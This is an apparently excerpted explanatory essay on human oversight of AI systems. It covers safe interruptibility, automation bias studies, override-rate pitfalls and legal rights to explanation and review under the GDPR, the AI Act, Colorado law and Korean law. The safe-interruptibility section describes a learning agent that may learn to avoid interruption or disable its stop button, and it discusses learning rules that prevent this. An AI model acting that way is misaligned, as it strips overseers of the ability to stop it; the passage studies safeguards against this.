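3. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally slowing down and stopping with its hazard lights on. It may do so no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, unless the system or the car has a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows for this function, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. The system must therefore recognise foreseeable problems, such as the end of the motorway, well in advance. The term "minimal risk" is accurate, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in some danger.

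Article 14 does not explicitly require a plan for when an overseer fails to respond, but the water utility should have one. Its controller could keep regulating the pressure while the alarm sounds, hand over to the backup after 30 seconds without a response, and call a second operator. If the controller itself is faulty, the backup should take over at once.

### How overrides distort later learning

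If the utility retrains its controller on operating records, successful overrides can make dangerous actions look safe. Suppose the controller sets a high pump speed 100 times, and without intervention the pressure would have exceeded the limit in 50 of those cases. Operators prevent 45 of these breaches, so the records contain only 5. A training program that ignores the overrides would estimate the risk at 5 per cent, when the risk without intervention is 50 per cent.

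Deleting the 45 interrupted cases hardly helps. The remaining 55 include 5 breaches, for an estimated risk of about 9 per cent. Deletion gives a correct estimate only if interruptions are unrelated to what would have happened next, given everything the controller can observe. But good operators intervene when they expect trouble, often because of something the controller's sensors don't detect.

The utility should instead mark every override and treat what would have happened without it as unknown. Engineers can then estimate that outcome by replaying the case in a simulator. The replay requires a log of both the controller's command and the operator's, which AESIA also recommends keeping.

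Overrides of the CV ranker can improve its training data by adding outcomes for applicants it ranked low. But recruiters choose those applicants because they see something promising in them, so the company still needs the random interviews in its change plan.

### Safe interruptibility

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions. If interruptions reduce those rewards, the system may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it, or even to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, proved that some learning rules avoid this problem under certain conditions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that newspapers had misunderstood the work as being about a "big red button". The hard part is training a system that does not learn to avoid its kill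 switch, which is itself easy to build.

In the formal model, people sometimes replace the learner's chosen action with their own. A learner is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, even as the probability of interruption in the chosen situations approaches 1. More exactly, let V* be the highest reward obtainable if interruptions stopped now, and V the reward that the learner's own behaviour would earn from the same point. The difference V* − V must shrink towards zero, even though people were interrupting the learner as it gained its experience.

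Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or go outside to fetch more valuable ones. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and carry it back in. Suppose sorting earns 0.6 and fetching a box earns 1, but rain interrupts half of the trips and an interrupted trip earns nothing. The owner still wants the robot to go outside whenever nobody stops it. Two common learning rules give different results:

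- Q-learning values a step by its immediate reward plus the value of the *best* next action: r + max Q(s′, a), leaving out any discount for later rewards. Once outside, the best next action is to fetch a box. Going outside is therefore worth 1, and the robot keeps doing it.
- Sarsa uses the next action *actually taken*: r + Q(s′, a′). Half the time, that action is the forced return. Going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside.

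Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change. Modified Sarsa learns from the next action the robot would have chosen itself, even if a person then forces a different one. The two also show that even an ideal learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

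The proofs require the robot to get enough uninterrupted experience. If people always stopped it outside, it would never discover what fetching a box is worth. Interruptions may become more reliable over time, but not too quickly. Suppose that on its nth visit to a situation the robot tries a random action with probability 1/√n, and people leave it alone with probability 1/√n. The chance of both is 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot keeps gaining the experience it needs. If each probability were 1/n, the chance of both would be 1/n², and the sum would never exceed about 1.64, so learning could stop too early.

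The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that there are finitely many situations, that the learner can fully observe them and reach each one from any other, that the world responds according to fixed rules, and that the learning rate decreases suitably. They cover only long-run behavior and set no limit on mistakes along the way. The water controller meets few of these conditions because pressures vary continuously, some leaks are invisible and the city changes. If the controller uses a neural network, even ordinary Q-learning may fail to settle on the right values. The theorem is a good reason to prefer an off-policy rule, but it does not prove that the utility's controller would be safely interruptible.

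The problem is harder with several learners, because interrupting one changes the data the others learn from. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that the conditions that make learners safely interruptible when they observe each other's actions are not sufficient for independent learners, which do not observe them. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they detect interruptions and discard the affected observations. A utility with a separate controller for each district would therefore have to signal all of them when an operator takes over one.

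A safely interruptible controller also learns nothing from the override itself. If the operator always acts before the pressure reaches the limit, and only a burst reduces the reward, the controller is not penalized for ordering high speeds. The utility should start reducing the reward when the pressure approaches the limit. It should also train the controller in a simulator, where failures can run to the end without anyone having to intervene.

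## Whether human overseers catch the system's errors

Suppose the CV ranker makes 10,000 decisions and 500 (5 per cent) are wrong. A recruiter reviews all 10,000, corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 3 per cent of the right ones. The recruiter removes 200 errors but adds 285 (3 per cent of 9,500), so the total rises from 500 to 585. The employer could still show an inspector a trained overseer with full power to intervene, even though the review increased the number of errors.

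### The break-even rule

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review removes errors at the rate c × e and adds them at the rate s × (1 − e). It therefore helps only if

c / s > (1 − e) / e.

With e at 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 19. The recruiter's ratio is 40/3, or about 13, which is too low. The same recruiter would be useful with a worse system:

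| System's error rate | Ratio the reviewer must exceed | Errors in 10,000 decisions without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4 | 2,000 | 1,440 |
| 5 per cent | 19 | 500 | 585 |
| 1 per cent | 99 | 100 | 357 |

A review that helps this year may do harm after a few successful updates, even if the recruiter works exactly as before.

The rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If leaving an error in place does k times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the required ratio falls to (1 − e)/(k × e). For the water controller, k could be very large, because taking over the pumps needlessly wastes some energy, while failing to take over when necessary could burst a main. In recruitment, either mistake can make a suitable applicant lose an interview, so an employer would have to justify any k above 1.

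### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07).

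A vendor can truthfully cite the first result to show that its product helps recruiters. For oversight, the relevant comparison is with the system running alone. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better performers (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis used the same design for two tasks, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. With an error rate of 27 per cent, the break-even ratio is only 2.7. The participants fell short of it on the reviews and exceeded it on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also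 better at judging when to trust the machine. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff.

The results varied widely between experiments, most of which predate today's language models. Three later randomised trials with doctors, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), fit the same pattern. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone did well. In the other two, AI advice improved the doctors' work, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

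### Recruiters and biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

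Each professional judged twelve pairs of applicants. A third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The last group was told that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the second group followed the fair model. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality.

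The professionals did not trust either model much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They rejected good advice but still absorbed bias. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Only a few euros per person were at stake and the job was artificial, so recruiters may take more care in real hiring.

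Reliance also varies greatly between settings. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another hiring experiment in which people followed a racially biased AI up to 90 per cent of the time, although they chose equally between groups without it. An employer can't assume its recruiters will behave like the participants in either study.

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. Its recruiters see a list of recommended candidates, which they may ignore, and can search a database of over 180,000 CVs that hides names, photos and gender. The study divides women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity:

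| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The top of the system's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for themselves | 0.85 |

Among candidates that recruiters took from the list, the ratio was 0.79, so the recruiters offset part of the system's bias. However, recruiters chose when to consult the list, and the kinds of job involved may explain some of the difference. The ratio also does not measure whether the candidates were suitable. Still, the recruiters could look beyond the list, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only choose between two applicants.

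### When the machine misleads an expert

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Medical studies can measure it fairly precisely because researchers usually know the right answer. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. A product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would be unlikely to reach a hospital, so these results show how strong the effect can be but not how often it occurs.

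Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI gave false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

Some studies report much lower figures, but these depend on the denominator. In a 2026 trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 0.6 per cent of 5,264 observations, but the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264. The study reports 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations but 10 per cent of those in which the AI was wrong, and the second percentage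 matters more for an overseer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

An overseer who always works with AI may become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had begun using AI to find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Before they started using the tool, they found adenomas, a common type of precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

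A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The seven inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI was introduced, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. The rates before and after AI did not differ significantly once adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced endoscopists' rates hardly changed. The results are compatible with a small loss of skill, but a fall as steep as the Polish one lies just outside their margins of error. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of polyp.

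A water utility has more reason than a hospital to worry about staff losing their skills, because endoscopists still perform every examination, while operators supervising a reliable controller may run the pumps by hand only a few times a year. The utility should record how well operators handle simulated faults before installing the controller, then repeat the same drills every few months.

### Allegheny County and the Polish job centres

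The best-known case of staff catching a system's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. They need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when the risk is above a certain level. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

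The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

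De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers probably succeeded because they heard the call, could look up the correct records in another system, and had made such decisions for years without a score. The fault corrupted data that people could check, which made it easier to catch than a misjudgement by a model with correct data. A recruiter could similarly notice that the CV ranker had missed one of an applicant's jobs, but only by opening the CV.

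Advisers in the Polish job centres that profiled unemployed people questioned fewer than 1% of the algorithm's decisions, according to Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca (2020). The advisers' workloads and managers probably explain much of the difference from Allegheny, though the systems and decisions also differed.

### Why an override rate alone proves nothing

It is tempting to conclude from such figures that a low override rate means rubber-stamping and a high one means real oversight. But advisers would also rarely override a system that was nearly always right. Three recruiters who each reverse 485 of the CV ranker's 10,000 decisions show how little the rate reveals:

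| Recruiter | Wrong decisions corrected (of 500) | Right decisions spoiled (of 9,500) | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 400 | 85 | 4.85 per cent | 185 |
| The one in the opening example | 200 | 285 | 4.85 per cent | 585 |
| Reverses decisions at random | 24 | 461 | 4.85 per cent | 937 |

A target for overrides could do harm, because recruiters could meet it by reversing decisions at random. The override rate is informative only if the employer also knows how many overrides were correct and how many errors recruiters let through.

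### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policy documents and argues that human oversight rules have two flaws, one of which is that most evidence suggests people cannot do what the rules expect of them. American judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

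The other flaw is that oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the person nearest the decision. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system made a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief called their investigative work "sloppy". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green says the people who chose to use such a system are responsible.

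Green would put the burden of proof on public agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, testing laypeople first and then the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and approve or reject it. Some uses would remain banned however well people oversaw them.

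Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They accept that it easily fails, but define it more broadly than one person checking one output. In their framework, some people correct single decisions, others watch for drift or unfairness across thousands of them, and compliance staff enforce the rules. If a recruiter cannot see that the ranker disadvantages women, a colleague with the aggregate figures may be able to. This answers part of Green's first objection, but only if that colleague can get the system changed.

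*Better together* makes a legal defence of human intervention by linking it to fair decisions, citing judgments of the EU Court of Justice on air passenger data and credit scoring. It treats fairness as more than the absence of bias. A person who considers someone's circumstances may make a decision fairer in that sense even if the number of errors stays the same. This is a serious argument for careful review, but it does not apply when an adviser has no time to listen.

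The AI Act also does more than the rules Green criticises, since it bans some practices outright, requires accuracy tests before sale, and adds oversight to these measures. But Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to test the system and its overseers together, and no public body has to approve a company's decision to use a CV ranker. Walter (2023) proposed using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory joint tests. This position is the most convincing because it keeps the human role where people catch errors and makes the organisation, not the overseer, responsible for the result. Employers can adopt it voluntarily.

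*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on the subject is conceptual or relies on controlled studies with artificial tasks, which leaves a gap between research and practice.

### What a deployer can measure

An employer needs estimates of c and s to use the break-even rule. It can also get these from the invented applicants it plants to test recruiters' attention, if it knows the right answer for each. The ranker should have made mistakes on some of them, such as placing a suitable applicant too low, and ranked others correctly. Some of the mistakes should be subtle, because a test with only obvious ones would overstate how many errors recruiters catch.

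Small tests are not enough to show whether human review helps. Suppose recruiters correct 20 of 50 planted errors and spoil 15 of 500 correct rankings. The ratio of these two rates is about 13, but its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 7 to 24, so the employer can't tell whether it exceeds the break-even value of 19. With four times as many cases and the same rates, the interval is about 10 to 18, and the employer can conclude that the review does harm. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who find a mistake in every third application will become unusually alert. An employer may therefore need a year to collect enough cases, or have to pool results with other employers that use the system.

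A panel can provide further evidence by judging a random sample of real overrides and accepted rankings without knowing which is which. The employer should compare overrides by applicants' sex, age and nationality where it lawfully holds the data, since recruiters may use their discretion to favour people like themselves.

Time per case is useful mainly as a warning sign. A recruiter who approves 100 rejections at four seconds each has not read the applications, but a long interval in the log may only mean that the recruiter was away from the desk. Workload is more informative when combined with results on the planted cases, for example by comparing the share of errors caught in the first and last hours of a shift. The size of mistakes matters as well as their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates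 less accurate.

### What has improved results

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing explanations or the AI's confidence. A better display may not help either. In user studies of AI agents, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

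Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has improved results in some experiments that Green cites, but problems persisted in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where experts also gave their own estimate first. Tools that help people check evidence look promising. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court cases against a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant material, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they needed less time. The comparison was with unaided reviewers, so it doesn't show that reviewers using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone.

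Overseers' working conditions also affect whether they catch errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overrides do not count against them where the employer measures speed. These recommendations are not tested results, but they address the problems reported from Poland.

Reviewing fewer decisions takes less work, and the break-even rule suggests it can also reduce errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applications are close to the cut-off or have unusual CVs, and the ranker is wrong about 200 of them. If the recruiter from the opening example reviews only these, correcting 80 errors and introducing 24 new ones, the total number of errors falls from 500 to 444.

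The employer could instead require two recruiters to agree on every reversal. If they judge independently and are equally good, together they will correct 16 per cent of the wrong decisions and reverse only 0.09 per cent of the right ones, which leaves about 429 errors. But needing a colleague's agreement can discourage recruiters from overriding the system at all, so the first recruiter should be able to put a rejection on hold immediately while a colleague reads the application.

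## The affected person's right to an explanation and a human review

A recruiter who overrides the CV ranker acts for the employer, and only intervenes if the ranking looks wrong. The applicant can't see the ranking and has no say in whether anyone intervenes. A right to an explanation and a review lets the applicant decide when to ask for them. The employer has to respond, and an authority or court can enforce the right.

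Applicants also know things that recruiters don't, such as whether they had a job during a period that the software treated as a career gap. This can make reviews on request more productive than routine ones. Suppose 5 per cent of all the ranker's decisions are wrong, but 20 per cent of the decisions that applicants contest are wrong. By the break-even rule, someone who reviews every decision must correct wrong ones at more than 19 times the rate at which they spoil right ones to reduce errors overall. For contested decisions, a ratio above 4 is enough. But people contest only the decisions they know about and feel able to challenge.

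### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can breach it even if no applicant objects. For the CV ranker, four questions matter:

1. *Did software alone make the decision?* If a recruiter reads all 200 applications and treats the rank as one consideration among several, Article 22 does not apply. If the recruiter opens only the top 20, nobody has considered the applicant in 90th place. Token involvement isn't enough either. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human part in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.
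2. *Is the effect serious enough?* Recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, alongside the automatic refusal of credit.
3. *Does an exception apply?* There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. EU data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automatic shortlisting. An employer with 200, which one recruiter can read in ten hours, would struggle to show that. Consent is also doubtful, because someone who needs a job can hardly refuse.
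4. *Are the safeguards in place?* An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest as well.

The article does not describe the human intervention further. Just running the ranker again is not a useful intervention, but the article sets no standard for the reviewer's training, independence or time.

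### When a score is itself the decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a bank refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that only its customers made decisions.

The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox) when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it.

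The CV-ranking company's position differs slightly because it normally processes applications on the employer's instructions, so the employer is responsible for answering applicants. The ruling makes it harder for an employer to argue that a recruiter's click on "reject" turned the ranking into a human decision. The Court did not quantify "strongly", so it is unclear how often recruiters would have to depart from the ranking for the rule not to apply.

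### What an explanation must contain

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

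An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the explanation was sufficient, even though the company had added nothing to it since. A second court then asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value given to each item of her data and, so that she could check the company's answer, other scores calculated under the same rule over a twelve-month period.

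The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. In a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

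People can read the explanation they receive but may not be able to verify it, and CK's experience shows that a company's account may not match what its system did. Checking is left largely to authorities and courts. If a company believes that the information is a trade secret or would reveal other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An employer is also unlikely to be excused from explaining a rejection because its own contract with the CV-ranking company keeps it from learning why the system rejected someone.

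The GDPR clearly gives people a right to this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22. When a recruiter genuinely makes the decision, applicants can still obtain a copy of their personal data, including the score, but they may not be entitled to the reasoning behind the score.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus, on data law, which would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would remove the main obstacle to rejecting 200 applicants automatically. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi then found that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. That text was a negotiating draft,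 and the current wording applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers many decisions that Article 22 doesn't, because it doesn't require full automation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

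The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. A rejected job applicant can therefore use it, but a resident whose street was flooded by the water controller cannot, nor can a patient whose insulin pump gave the wrong dose. The deployer, in the applicant's case the employer, must give the explanation, so the employer's contract with the CV-ranking company should require the company to supply the information needed for it. Under Article 26(11), the employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a system.

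Recital 171 describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, but the article does not contain that word, and a recital cannot narrow the article. The article's wording would therefore count against an employer who argued that a decision falls outside the right because the system's ranking counted for only a third of it.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The GDPR governs the explanation if software alone rejected the applicant, while Article 86 applies if a recruiter made a real decision with the ranking's help. Article 86 gives no right to a human review, and the Act sets no maximum fine for breaching it, so the penalty depends on national law.

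The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The article is outside the chapter whose rules the EU postponed, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Even after that date, because deployers count as operators, an employer using a ranker first sold before it may owe no explanation under Article 86 until the system's design changes significantly. Applicants would then have to rely on the GDPR.

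### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's first AI law, signed in May 2024, never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers systems that "materially influence" decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans, including by ranking people, so it covers the CV ranker even when a recruiter is involved.

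Under this law, the employer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, and without waiting for a request, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. On request, it must supply the system's name and version number and the sources of the personal data, as far as the developer has provided them. People can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also obtain a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and must consider the primary evidence rather than default to the system's output.

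The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would add detail that the GDPR lacks. Employers would have to give specific reasons and disclose any score behind them. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who did not make the original decision. The reviewer would have to finish within 45 days and could not use any automated system to help.

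Parts of the draft are less convincing. In one example, a shop's reviewer confirms a credit refusal after checking only that the software worked as intended, which is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement for primary evidence. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but a careless reviewer can reverse decisions too.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the law takes effect. Enforcement may start even later, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and LawFuel reported in June that a court had suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. People can still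 sue under existing discrimination law.

California's rules start on the same day but cover only decisions made without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They generally require either an opt-out or a human appeal. Hiring tools are exempt from that requirement if they only assess ability to do the job, work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places more of the duties on the supplier. It classes AI used in hiring and loan assessment as "high-impact". Suppliers of such systems must arrange human supervision and plan how to explain the results, the main criteria and the training data, as far as technically feasible. An employer that only uses such a system may have no duties under the Act. The Act states as a principle that affected people should be able to receive a meaningful explanation,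 but it creates no appeal procedure for them. The government announced that it would not impose fines under the Act for at least the first year. South Korea's data protection law is closer to Article 22 of the GDPR. Since March 2024, it has let people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights, or ask for an explanation.

| Law | Decisions covered | Explanation | Human review on request |
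|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fully automated, with serious effects | Procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of most Annex III systems | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No |
| Colorado | Materially influenced by a system | Role of the system, without a request; version and data sources on request | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
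| Korean AI Basic Act | Made with high-impact AI | Main criteria, if technically feasible | No, but suppliers must arrange supervision |

### Answering a rejected applicant

Suppose 200 people apply in May for a job as a payroll clerk. The ranker puts one of them 90th, with a score of 61. The employer interviews the top 20, the lowest of whom scored 73, and rejects the others without reading their applications. In August, the applicant ranked 90th asks why they were rejected.

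The employer could send her the formula. A model far simpler than the real one might calculate the score as 100/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of 400 terms and one of them is −0.03 × g. This formula is complete and correct, but she couldn't learn from it that g stands for months without a job or that the software set it to 26 in her case. She would have to find both facts, and the other 399 values, before she could object to anything.

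With the stored inputs and the same version of the model, the employer can work out what she needs to know. Her z was about 0.45. Without the gap it would have been 0.78 higher, which gives a score of 77. With a gap of seven months she would have scored just over 73, and with eight months just under. A lawful answer could read:

> Our software scored 200 applications, and we interviewed the 20 people with the highest scores. You scored 61 and came 90th. The lowest score among those we interviewed was 73. No recruiter read your application before we rejected it. The software used the work history, qualifications and skills it found in your CV. We attach a copy of this information and of your score. Your score was low mainly because the software found no job between March 2021 and April 2023. If the gap had been seven months or less and everything else the same, we would have interviewed you.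 If any of this is wrong, or if you want to tell us more about that period, you can reply to this letter. A recruiter who took no part in the first decision will then read your full application without seeing the score. The recruiter can change the decision and will give you reasons. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The applicant can now reply that she worked throughout those two years and that the software missed a job listed in her CV. Or she might explain that she was caring for a child, which could support a claim of indirect sex discrimination. The employer also admits in the letter that nobody read her application. With only 200 applicants, the employer would probably fail the necessity test, so the decision may be unlawful even if the explanation is lawful.

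An employer can also abuse this kind of explanation. "With a master's degree, you would have been interviewed" might be just as true, but it would hide the career gap. Attribution methods can disagree about which factor mattered most, so the employer should test the stated reason by rerunning the decision and prefer reasons the applicant can check or dispute.

### If the model has changed since

By August, the company has replaced the April version of the ranker with the July one. Suppose the July version gives the same application a score of 75. If the employer based its explanation on that version, it would be telling a rejected applicant that her score was high enough, much as Dun & Bradstreet did to CK. Under the Court's words "actually applied", the employer must explain what the April version did.

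If the company has deleted that version of the system, the logs may still contain the score and the inputs, but not why the inputs led to that score. The employer should admit this and offer a fresh human review. The review may repair the harm, but it does not explain the original decision. Colorado's August draft explicitly puts a deployer in breach if it cannot explain how a system influenced a decision.

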